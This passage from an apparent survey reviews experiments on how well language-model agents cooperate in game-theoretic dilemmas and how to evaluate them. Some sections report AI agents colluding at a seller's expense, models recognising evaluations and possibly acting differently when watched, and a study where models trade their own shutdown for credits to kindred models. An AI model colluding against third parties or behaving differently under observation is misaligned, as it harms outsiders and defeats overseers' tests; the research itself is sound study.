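- **Public goods game:** three players can each pay 1 into a shared pot that grows by half, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of each 1 it pays in.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate, but the partner can instead take 20 and leave the investor with nothing.
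- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. At 5 each, either gains by dropping to 4, and the undercutting continues down to 2.

The models played each dilemma once without changes and then under each mechanism. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that chance is well above the roughly 54% needed for a threat of three rounds of punishment to deter defection. With reputation, partners changed every round. In a simple version, players saw their partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of their partner's earlier partners, of those players' partners, and so on.

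For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on the proposals. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed. Every combination of models played each game three times, except in the reputation games, where partners varied anyway. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

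The table uses a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first column gives the averages Tewolde and colleagues report, and the other columns show the paper's raw averages for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Rules | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
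| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. When the same models could sign contracts, the average payoff rose from near the bottom of the scale to four fifths of the way up. Only the rules changed, so they account for the rise.

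But the best rules depended on the game. Contracts had a large advantage in the public goods game but did worse than repetition in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt, where agents need confidence in each other rather than protection from cheating. The ranking of the rules almost reversed in that game. Out of 5 points, the models averaged 4.96 with simple records, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only about 3.5 with contracts, perhaps because the contracts were confusing.

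These results also come from particular versions of each mechanism, as Tewolde emphasises in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. A contract in CoopEval is one number for each action, and software applies it without error. In the board-game experiment described earlier, where a contract had to cover a route and a judge model had to interpret it, contracts in ordinary English did not raise scores. The reputation systems gave the models raw histories but no shared standard for judging them. Wolitzky's marks, which count a defection against an agent only if its partner was in good standing, might have worked better.

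### Equal guarantees and unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that makes these differences more surprising. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, then adding any of the four kinds of mechanism produces a game in which some equilibrium reaches the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The equilibrium is also "subgame perfect", which means that no player would gain by departing from its strategy even after someone else has broken the plan, so the players' threats are credible.

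The proof uses variations on grim trigger, in which players punish deviations by returning to the original equilibrium. With mediation, for example, every player proposes a mediator that cooperates only if all players delegate, and votes for and delegates to only mediators of that kind.

The guarantees in the experiment are not quite equal. For simple records, and for any version that shows only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a cooperative Nash equilibrium exists, so the threats behind it need not be credible. This difference doesn't explain the scores, because simple records did better than fuller ones, and repetition did much better than either.

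A simple strategy for reaching full cooperation was therefore available under every mechanism, and the models, games and instructions were the same. The differences must come from how well the models found that strategy, coordinated on it and carried it out. Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states what an agent will gain or lose by each action, whereas an agent using a record has to work out how someone's past behavior predicts their future behavior and how strangers will interpret its own choice.

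Several details fit this explanation. The models did worse when they had more information about their partners' pasts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, which would give agents little reason to earn a good record.

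But the models may also have understood the rules and doubted each other. The theorem leaves universal defection as an equilibrium under every mechanism, so an agent that expects the others to defect can be right to defect too. Mechanisms differ in how much this matters:

- Once a well-designed contract is in force, cooperating is best whatever the others do.
- A well-designed mediator makes delegating weakly dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no mediator can do this in the trust game or the traveler's dilemma.
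- With repetition, cooperating pays off only if the partner will respond to it.
- With reputation, it pays off only if future strangers will read the record and respond.

The average scores follow the same order as the list. Uncertainty about other players also appeared in the models' written reasoning in 58% of cases under reputation, far more often than under the other mechanisms. This uncertainty was reasonable, since some of the other models did defect. Agents therefore have to be able to use a mechanism and have reason to expect that others will use it.

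### When successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a changing population. The six models started with equal shares, and at each of 1,000 steps, those with higher payoffs against the current mix increased their share. The table gives the average payoff before and after. The method does not work for reputation, where partners change every round.

| Rules | Equal shares | After selection |
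|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The same selection process therefore removed the little cooperation that existed without a mechanism and made cooperation nearly complete with one. GPT-4o did worst both without a mechanism and with a mediator, but for opposite reasons. It cooperated with models that defected when there was no mechanism, and often failed to delegate when there was a mediator. Users who switched to whichever model earned more would have abandoned it in both cases.

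Repetition's score rose from an earlier 0.587 to a final 0.992 with no change in its rules, so the earlier score reflects the mixture of models at least as much as the mechanism. A model's success also depends on the mixture. In one simulated population playing the public goods game with contracts, Qwen ranked second at first and second to last by the end.

### The same rules with different models

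The reverse comparison keeps the rules the same and varies the models. The table below shows each model's own average payoff across the four dilemmas when it played against the whole set of models, on the same scale as before.

| Rules | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
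| Reputation, fuller records | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

A model can also earn more by exploiting others, so a high payoff does not mean that it is cooperative. GPT-4o had the lowest payoff without a mechanism because it was the only model that regularly cooperated. Payoffs can exceed 1 under contracts because payments move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which helps explain its low score there.

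No model was best or worst under every set of rules. Gemini without reasoning earned the most with contracts and the least under both kinds of reputation. GPT-4o was far behind the others with mediation but slightly above average with reputation. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that delegating to the mediator was the dominant choice but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable", so the mediator could do little to help it.

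Differences between the rules account for about 75% of the variation among the 36 payoffs in the table, and differences between the models for about 7%. The remaining 17% or so comes from particular combinations of model and rules, together with chance. On these figures, knowing the rules would help much more in predicting a model's payoff than knowing which model was playing.

That conclusion depends heavily on which rules are in the table. If we keep only the rows for mediation and contracts, with the same models and payoffs, the models account for about 79% of the variation and the rules for about 5%. The rules dominated the first calculation because it compared very effective mechanisms with weak ones and with none at all. A different set of models would also change the result, since much of the variation between models comes from GPT-4o. We can therefore say how much of cooperation is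 due to rules only for a given set of rules and agents.

The effects of rules and agents are also harder to separate than the table suggests, because the models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least weakly dominant. Voting let a group use its best proposal, so one competent drafter was often enough. Much of a model's payoff under contracts may therefore come from its partner's drafting, although the table shows the improvement as an effect of the rules.

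### Reasoning models in the same games

In CoopEval, the two versions of Gemini earned nearly the same payoffs under most rules, so reasoning made little difference. In an earlier paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that it made a large difference. They gave the same games to pairs of models from the same company, one with extended reasoning and one without. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is ours with every payoff multiplied by 100. In their public goods game, four players could each contribute 100 points to a fund that doubled the contributions. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 one-shot trials.

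| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

Here the rules were fixed, and replacing a non-reasoning model with a reasoning model from the same company lowered the cooperation rate by as much as 98 percentage points. Reasoning does not explain all of the variation, since DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without it and Claude nearly always cooperated with it.

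Two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also changed how a single model reached its decision. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials of the public goods game when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered its cooperation rate by 58%.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o copies gained an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 copies gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time at first and o1 20%, but their rates moved closer together and ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

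These results seem to conflict with CoopEval, where recent models defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning. One likely reason is that the instructions differed. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points. Li and Shirado set no goal, and told the models that the best strategy, the level of trust and any future interaction were uncertain. When the instructions set no goal, the choice of goal is left to the model. Beckmann would object that keeping the points fixed, as Li and Shirado did, does not keep the game fixed.

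GPT-4o took part in both experiments, cooperating in 95% of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas and in about half of those in CoopEval. But CoopEval also made it reason step by step, which by itself greatly lowered its cooperation in the public goods game, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the goal and how much from the reasoning. The models have changed as well. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models that answer directly now defect because developers train them on text produced by reasoning models.

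The instructions may also explain part of o1's poor record over ten rounds. Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would continue, whereas CoopEval stated the chance of another round. An agent that doesn't know more rounds will follow has less reason to cooperate now. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment with sanctions supports the finding that reasoning models are less cooperative, but that finding applies most clearly where self-interest favors defection or where the prompt does not reveal the benefits of cooperating.

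### One model, several instructions

In a more recent experiment, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) directly varied the instructions, using copies of Gemini Pro in two games. In the first, agents bid for a resource, and each pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it. If there are two agents and the whole resource is worth 2 to each, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, and each gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and gain 0.9 each, but either could then do better by bidding more.

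When Yao and colleagues told each agent to maximise its payoff in the current round only, the agents reached the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, the agents changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. In a third prompt, the researchers explained that everyone would gain if all lowered their bids together, and advised the agents to signal by bidding low, match low bids and punish exploitation. Pairs of agents given this prompt came close to the highest joint payoff.

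The second game was a Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which each agent chooses a quantity. In the version Yao and colleagues describe, each unit earned an agent 15 minus the total quantity chosen. The two agents began at the Nash equilibrium, where each chose 5 units and received a payoff of 25. One then cut its quantity step by step, and the other followed. By the fifth round, they had reached the best joint outcome, where each chose 3.75 units and received about 28.

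The researchers then made one player raise its quantity. The other retaliated in the same round, then went back to cooperating in the next, when its opponent cut its quantity sharply. Cooperation faded as the known last round approached, and in that round an agent played its best response. Teo's small Qwen models, by contrast, kept cooperating to the end. Theory predicts that self-interested agents won't cooperate at all if they know which round is last, so these agents' behavior fell between that prediction and the behavior of the Qwen models.

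Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate if they have several rounds and know they can all gain. This is compatible with CoopEval, where the same kind of self-interested instruction led to defection in a single round and to a good deal of cooperation over many rounds. But the prompt for the bidding game mentioned the shared gain and also supplied a strategy, so the results are better evidence of whether the model could carry out a cooperative plan than of whether it would have thought of one.

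The rules also affected cooperation among more than two agents, which developed when each could see what every other agent had done. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the best joint outcomes, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the models' concern for fairness, which requires comparing individuals. A total also doesn't show which agent defected, so the others can't retaliate against that agent specifically.

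Cooperation between these agents can hurt others. When two bidders lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, each gains 0.4 and the seller loses 0.8. The bidders still get the same shares of the resource, so their entire gain comes from the seller.

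## How can an evaluation separate the agent's part from the game's?

The two bidders who held down their bids together were good at cooperating, even though the seller received less money as a result. An evaluator might want to know how good they were, and whether they would do as well in another auction. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes a way to calculate this. The paper studies cases in which several people, called principals, each leave their decisions to an AI agent, as our two manufacturers did.

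The principals can end up badly off for four reasons, and Sourbut and colleagues score each one separately. An agent may want something other than what its principal wants (individual alignment) or be bad at getting what it wants (individual capability). The agents may also want different things from each other (collective alignment) or be unable to work together despite their differences (collective capability). A score of 1 means the problem is absent. The alignment scores depend only on the payoffs, while the capability scores depend on how the agents play.

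### Keeping cooperation out of the payoffs

Sourbut and colleagues decide against writing the agents' means of cooperating into the rules of the game, as a game theorist would. Doing so would mix up how far the agents share interests with how well they overcome conflicting interests.

In our base Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's favorite outcome is the other's least favorite, and their collective alignment is only about 0.05 on the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments. The contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5 gives both agents the same payoff in every outcome, so writing it into the game raises their collective alignment to 1. But neither agent has come to care about the other, and both would defect again if the contract lapsed. The score for overcoming conflict also can't measure anything in the new game, because the agents' payoffs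 no longer conflict.

Sourbut and colleagues therefore leave the base game as it is and ask how much better the agents do than it predicts. For rational agents, the definition comes to this:

collective capability = (average payoff achieved − equilibrium payoff) / (best possible average payoff − equilibrium payoff)

The equilibrium payoff is the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In our game it is 1, and the best possible average is 2. Suppose two rational agents manage to cooperate with each other six times in ten and both defect the rest of the time. They average 1.6, so their collective capability is (1.6 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. For less rational agents, the figure subtracted from the achieved payoff is the worst result that agents with their failings could settle into.

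By design, the definition of collective capability leaves out how the agents achieved their result, so promises, messages, norms and institutions all count equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CoopEval uses the same scale, so the same six models would have a collective capability of 0.10 with no mechanism and 0.84 with contracts. The score measures a group together with its institutions, so an evaluator can't treat it as a property of the models.

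The separation also depends on what the evaluator counts as the base game. Sourbut and colleagues remark in a footnote that if cooperative powers were written into the game, agents with better powers would never face a true Prisoner's Dilemma. That is close to Binmore's objection to Gauthier. They avoid the objection by measuring against the game as it would be without those powers, but someone has to decide which game that is. A platform's owner might count the platform's standard contract as part of the base game, in which case the agents would get no credit for succeeding under it.

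### Watching agents alone and together

An average payoff can't distinguish cooperation from carelessness. Suppose two agents each toss a weighted coin and cooperate 60% of the time, whatever the other does. They also earn 1.6 on average. Their collective capability is 0.6 too, because the worst result that careless agents could settle into in this game is still mutual defection.

To find the difference, an evaluator has to test each agent on its own, against a partner whose action it can't influence. A rational agent will then defect every time. The coin-tosser will still cooperate 60% of the time, so its individual capability is only 0.4, on a scale where 0 means always giving the worst reply and 1 means always giving the best. Sourbut and colleagues make the general point that an evaluator who sees agents only as a group, or only alone, can't tell how well they would do in the other setting.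 Capability is harder to estimate than alignment, since it requires comparing what the agents achieved with outcomes that capable agents may never let happen. Even with both kinds of observation, their method gives only upper limits.

Yadav and colleagues isolated an agent's part by letting software take over half of an exchange of information. The table gives results for some of their models as a share of the best possible output.

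| Model | Model asks and answers | Software asks, model answers | Software answers, model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite fault to o3. It shares information readily but is bad at requesting what it needs and submitting finished work. A single score for the whole task would have hidden this difference.

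The results for o3-mini are puzzling, though, because the model reached 50% when its copies did everything but only 17% when software made their requests for them. When the copies wrote their own requests, they answered about 95% of them. The software asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, and answering all those requests may be a different task from answering a few from other copies. Some of the apparent unwillingness may therefore come from the method, because automating one side of an exchange changes the game for the other side.

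### Testing traits instead of dilemmas

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that we would learn little from more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. Simple games leave out too much, and in complicated ones it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also react to wording that is irrelevant to the game, and their training data probably includes discussions of the classic dilemmas. An agent too confused to pursue its own goals may, like the coin-tosser, look cooperative and falsely reassure its developers. This last problem applies less to recent models, which defected almost every time in CoopEval's one-shot dilemmas when told to maximise their points.

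Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behavior into traits. Researchers would study how each trait affects group outcomes and, separately, measure how strongly a given agent has it. They can test one trait with many tasks, so the result depends less on any one story or payoff table. They would then use simulated dilemmas to check predictions, such as that a group of agents with certain traits will sustain a shared resource.

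Many of the traits involve both a capability (what an agent can do) and a propensity (what it tends to do). A model may be able to deceive but rarely do it. An agent may also tend to do something it can't do well. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón et al., 2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a game where apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. The agents were inclined to cooperate but showed no clear grasp of how to do it effectively.

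Tilli sorts the traits into five clusters and leaves the agents' setting out of scope. But many traits have no effect unless the setting provides what they need. The table lists one trait from each cluster with what the setting must provide.

| Cluster | Trait | What the setting has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | How heavily the agent discounts later rewards | Later rounds in which today's choice matters |
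| Modelling itself and others | Judging whom to trust | Evidence about partners |
| Communication and commitments | Making others believe it | Something partners can check, or an option to give up |
| Norms | Punishing those who wrong others | A means of punishing, and a record of who did what |
| Strategy | Looking for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off | A way to propose them |

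Altruism is an exception. An agent that values its partner's payoff more than half as much as its own will cooperate in our Prisoner's Dilemma without any device or record.

Whether an agent cooperates can depend on both its patience and the game's chance of another round, *d*. If both agents respond to a single defection by defecting forever, a fully patient agent cooperates when *d* is at least one half. An agent that values each round at only *b* times the round before cooperates when *b* × *d* is at least one half. With *b* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.6, the product is 0.48, so the agent defects. A platform could get it to cooperate by raising *d* to 0.7, and a developer could do so by raising *b* to 0.9. A buyer needs both numbers to predict what the agent will do. The main attraction of measuring traits is that someone with both numbers can predict the agent's behavior on a platform where nobody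 has tested it.

Tilli acknowledges that the prediction is only as good as the list of traits. The traits overlap, an agent may show one in some groups but not in others, and the analysis could be invalid if researchers define a trait badly or leave one out.

Perrault and Wilder try to infer a model's motive from its behavior. They told each model that it had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep, and that an instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down for good. Each model chose between packages that set what it and another model would earn. The experimenters varied the payoffs, the description of the other model, and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

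In this environment, GPT Sol 5.6 gave more weight to the other model's credits when choices were public, so some of its generosity depended on that rule. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own even in private, and making choices public changed little, so its cooperation would largely survive the loss of public records. An evaluator who tested the models only with public choices could not have detected this difference.

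Sol's choices also depended on a single word in the prompt. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give another model 10,000 extra credits when the prompt called that model Sol's "continuation", but hardly ever when the prompt called it a "fork" and described it identically. No difference in incentives could explain this. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol puts some value on models it regards as close to itself, but they warn that current models' dispositions shift with the framing and may not carry over to other settings.

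### A card for the rules

AI companies publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how the company tested it and what its limits are. Tewolde suggests documenting the game's part too, with a "mechanism card" for each cooperation mechanism. The card would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the exact version that researchers tested, how well that version worked and what safety failures they observed.

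A card for the mediator in our Prisoner's Dilemma would list its requirement (an honest third party) and its guarantee (delegating never yields a lower payoff than defecting). For the version in CoopEval, the card would also record that GPT-4o often failed to delegate.

A mechanism's guarantee holds for any agents that meet the theorem's assumptions, but its performance figures hold only for the models tested. A mechanism card therefore has to name those models, just as a list of an agent's traits has to name the setting. Tewolde also wants evaluators to ask who benefits from the cooperation and who is harmed by it.

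### Unfamiliar partners

An evaluation can also keep the rules familiar and change the other agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents that learn by trial and error. It calls the physical world and its rules the "substrate" and the other agents in it the "background population". Each combination of the two is a test scenario, and the paper includes more than 80. Developers can train their agents in a substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the assumption that agents already know the substrate, to isolate how they handle new social situations.

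Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some scenarios therefore put a few of the tested agents among many strangers, which often tests whether they pick up local conventions. Others put a few strangers among many tested agents, to see whether the tested agents still cooperate with one another. A third kind uses copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

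The background agents do not learn during the test, so they count mathematically as part of the game. Our Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this is reasonable. If the partner always cooperates, the tested agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the partner cooperates if and only if the agent does, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent that always defects therefore gets 3 with the first partner and 1 with the second, although the rules are the same.

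This example also shows a weakness in the main score. It counts only the tested agents' payoffs, so it rewards exploiting a naive partner. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording the background population's payoffs as well, which would put the naive partner's 0 next to the defector's 3. They also found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own.

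The Concordia contest applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams competed by writing the software around it, such as the agent's memory and the steps it took before acting. In the text-based scenarios, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

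The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone, which let them treat an agent's own success as a sign of cooperation. The final test had 14 new scenarios, with unfamiliar partners and different times, places and numbers of players. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organisers called the "rational agent".

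Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it would demand. The average agent's expected score was ten to twenty percentage points lower for each label a setting had from among persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

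Because every agent used the same language model, differences between them must come from the teams' software. The low average is harder to interpret. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tailored them too closely to those scenarios. The final test changed the partners and the details of the settings at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused a drop in an agent's score. Gemma also sometimes produced no meaningful output. The figure of 0.426 describes software built around a small model from 2024, so it is not an estimate of how well current models cooperate.

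### Good at cooperating, and for whom?

A pair can get a high cooperation score from a very unequal deal. Suppose Row can publicly bind itself before play, and Column can't. Row commits to cooperating 60% of the time if Column cooperates, and to defecting if Column defects. Column gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and Row gets 2.4. The average is 1.8, which gives the pair a collective capability of 0.8, higher than the 0.6 of the pair that shared its gains equally. Row got this deal by using the same power to bind itself that it would need to make a fair promise.

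Dafoe and colleagues warn that this is common. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, one that can sound honest can deceive, and one that can commit itself can make threats as well as promises. Some skills may favor cooperation more than others. For example, an agent can ignore cheap talk that does it no good, and commitments that need everyone's agreement may be harder to abuse than one-sided ones. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence would do more good than harm, partly because gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel out. Row's deal fits that hypothesis, since Row could impose it only because Column lacked the same power.

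The score also leaves out effects on anyone who isn't a player. The two bidders each bid 0.1, which took them four fifths of the way from the Nash equilibrium to their best joint payoff, so their collective capability was 0.8 regardless of how much the seller lost. If we count the seller as a third player, there is no cooperation to score, because bids only move money between players and the total payoff never changes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion" and notes that it can also arise between agents whose interests don't conflict, if they share a goal that people don't.

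Even the agents' own principals may lose out. In the main example of Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The cars do best in total if they take different roads, and it doesn't matter to them which car takes which. But one passenger would prefer the beach. The passengers' payoffs total 10 if that passenger's car takes the beach road and 6 if the other car does. The cars could therefore have perfect collective capability and still choose the outcome that is worse for their passengers.

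A model can also cooperate generously in one test and hardly at all in another, and a single cooperation score would hide the difference. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model on rewards for the group's collective performance and tested a smaller version in situations outside its training. In one, a crew was short of air, and enough agents gave up their places in time to save the others in all 270 runs up to a late stage of training. In a public goods game, though, cooperation depended on enforcement. The agents kept tokens or gave them to their own team, and the pool that benefited all eight agents never got more than 1% of what they allocated.

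### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that agents behave in tests as they would elsewhere. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) observe in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated, which undermines the results if they then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal workings. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

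Models do not always mention an evaluation when they detect one. Perrault and Wilder searched their models' reasoning and stated reasons for any reference to a test or simulation. In the ordinary version of their experiment, such references appeared in 19% of GLM 5.3's responses and 4% of Claude Fable 5.1's. When the prompt explicitly described the task as an evaluation, the rates rose only to 46% and 29%. For GPT Sol 5.6, references appeared in 4 of 400 responses across all versions. These rates are therefore a lower limit on how often the models detected the evaluation.

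When a strategic agent recognises a test, the game changes, because someone is watching who may retrain the agent or refuse to buy it if it defects. An agent that cares about this has a reason to cooperate in the test that it won't have on a private platform. The evaluator may then credit the agent with cooperation that the evaluator's presence caused.

### What a report should state

A cooperation score means little without four facts. The first is which agent took the test, including the model's version, its instructions and the software around it, since telling a model to maximise its own points can change what it does. The second is who the agent's partners were. The third is what the rules were, including who drafted the contracts and who could see the records. The fourth is the range of partners and rules over which the evaluator averaged the score.

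That range can determine the result. The agent that never picks a dominated action gets 2 against its own copy with the mediator and 1 without. If half the tests include the mediator, it averages 1.5. If nine in ten do, the same agent averages 1.9. If an evaluator reports the two results separately, readers don't have to guess the mixture, and a buyer can look up the result that matches the platform where the agent will work.

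A useful report for the two manufacturers might state that copies of their purchasing model, told to maximise the firm's profit, kept nearly all their agreements with each other when a breach meant losing a deposit, about half when it meant only a bad rating, and almost none when there was no penalty. It would also give the corresponding figures for agreements with other companies' models. From such a report, the firms could have predicted what would happen to their reserves on a platform without deposits.

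## Should developers train the agents or change the rules?

If such a report predicts that the two manufacturers' agents will stop holding reserves on a platform without deposits, the agents' developer could retrain them to keep their word, or the platform could start taking deposits. Researchers have tried both kinds of remedy on agents that learn by reinforcement, which means they become more likely to repeat actions that earned more than usual.

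### Why learning leads to defection

Suppose Row cooperates with probability *x* and Column with probability *y*. In the base game, Row's average payoff is

1 + 2*y* − *x*.

Row's own cooperation costs it 1 and Column's cooperation gains it 2. Column's payoff is the same with *x* and *y* swapped. If each agent learns independently, treating the other as part of the scenery, they get worse results as they learn:

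1. Both start by cooperating half the time, and each averages 1.5.
2. Row finds that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so it cuts its cooperation to 40%. Row now averages 1.6 and Column 1.3.
3. Column finds the same thing and makes the same cut. Both now average 1.4.
4. They continue until neither cooperates, and each gets 1.

Each learning step raises the payoff of the agent that takes it but lowers the other agent's payoff by twice as much. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) simulated two such learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each began by cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 games, the chance that both would cooperate was 0.004%.

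Language models also become greedy with training, even in repeated games where they could reciprocate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three repeated dilemmas, rewarding each agent for its own payoff. All the models were fairly cooperative at first in the Prisoner's Dilemma but became greedy with training. They also ended up greedy in the other two games.

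### Giving the agent different motives

The easiest way to change an agent is to describe the character it should have. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5, long obsolete, could act on descriptions such as "altruistic" or "selfish". But an instruction that works in one game may fail in another. When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to reciprocate, it played something like tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in their two bargaining games.

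A developer can also build the motive into training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges actions.

Simple versions of these rewards have different weaknesses in our game. If Row's reward is the total payoff, cooperating always adds 1 to it, so Row learns to cooperate whatever Column does. A selfish Column then gets 3 and Row gets 0. If Row's reward is instead its own payoff, minus 1.5 whenever it betrays a cooperator, Row learns to cooperate only if Column cooperates more than two thirds of the time. A Column that always defects can't exploit this Row for long, but if both players learn with this reward and start out cooperating half the time, they both learn to defect.

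*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which moral training encouraged cooperation but could leave models more open to exploitation. Piche and colleagues measured how much an agent can lose to exploitation in a game where two agents divide ten coins each round. The coins are worth ten times as much to one agent as to the other, and only a message can reveal which agent that is. When paired with their own kind, agents trained to maximise the joint payoff earned 49.9 per round and greedy agents earned 27.5. But when a joint-payoff agent met a greedy one, the joint-payoff agent earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

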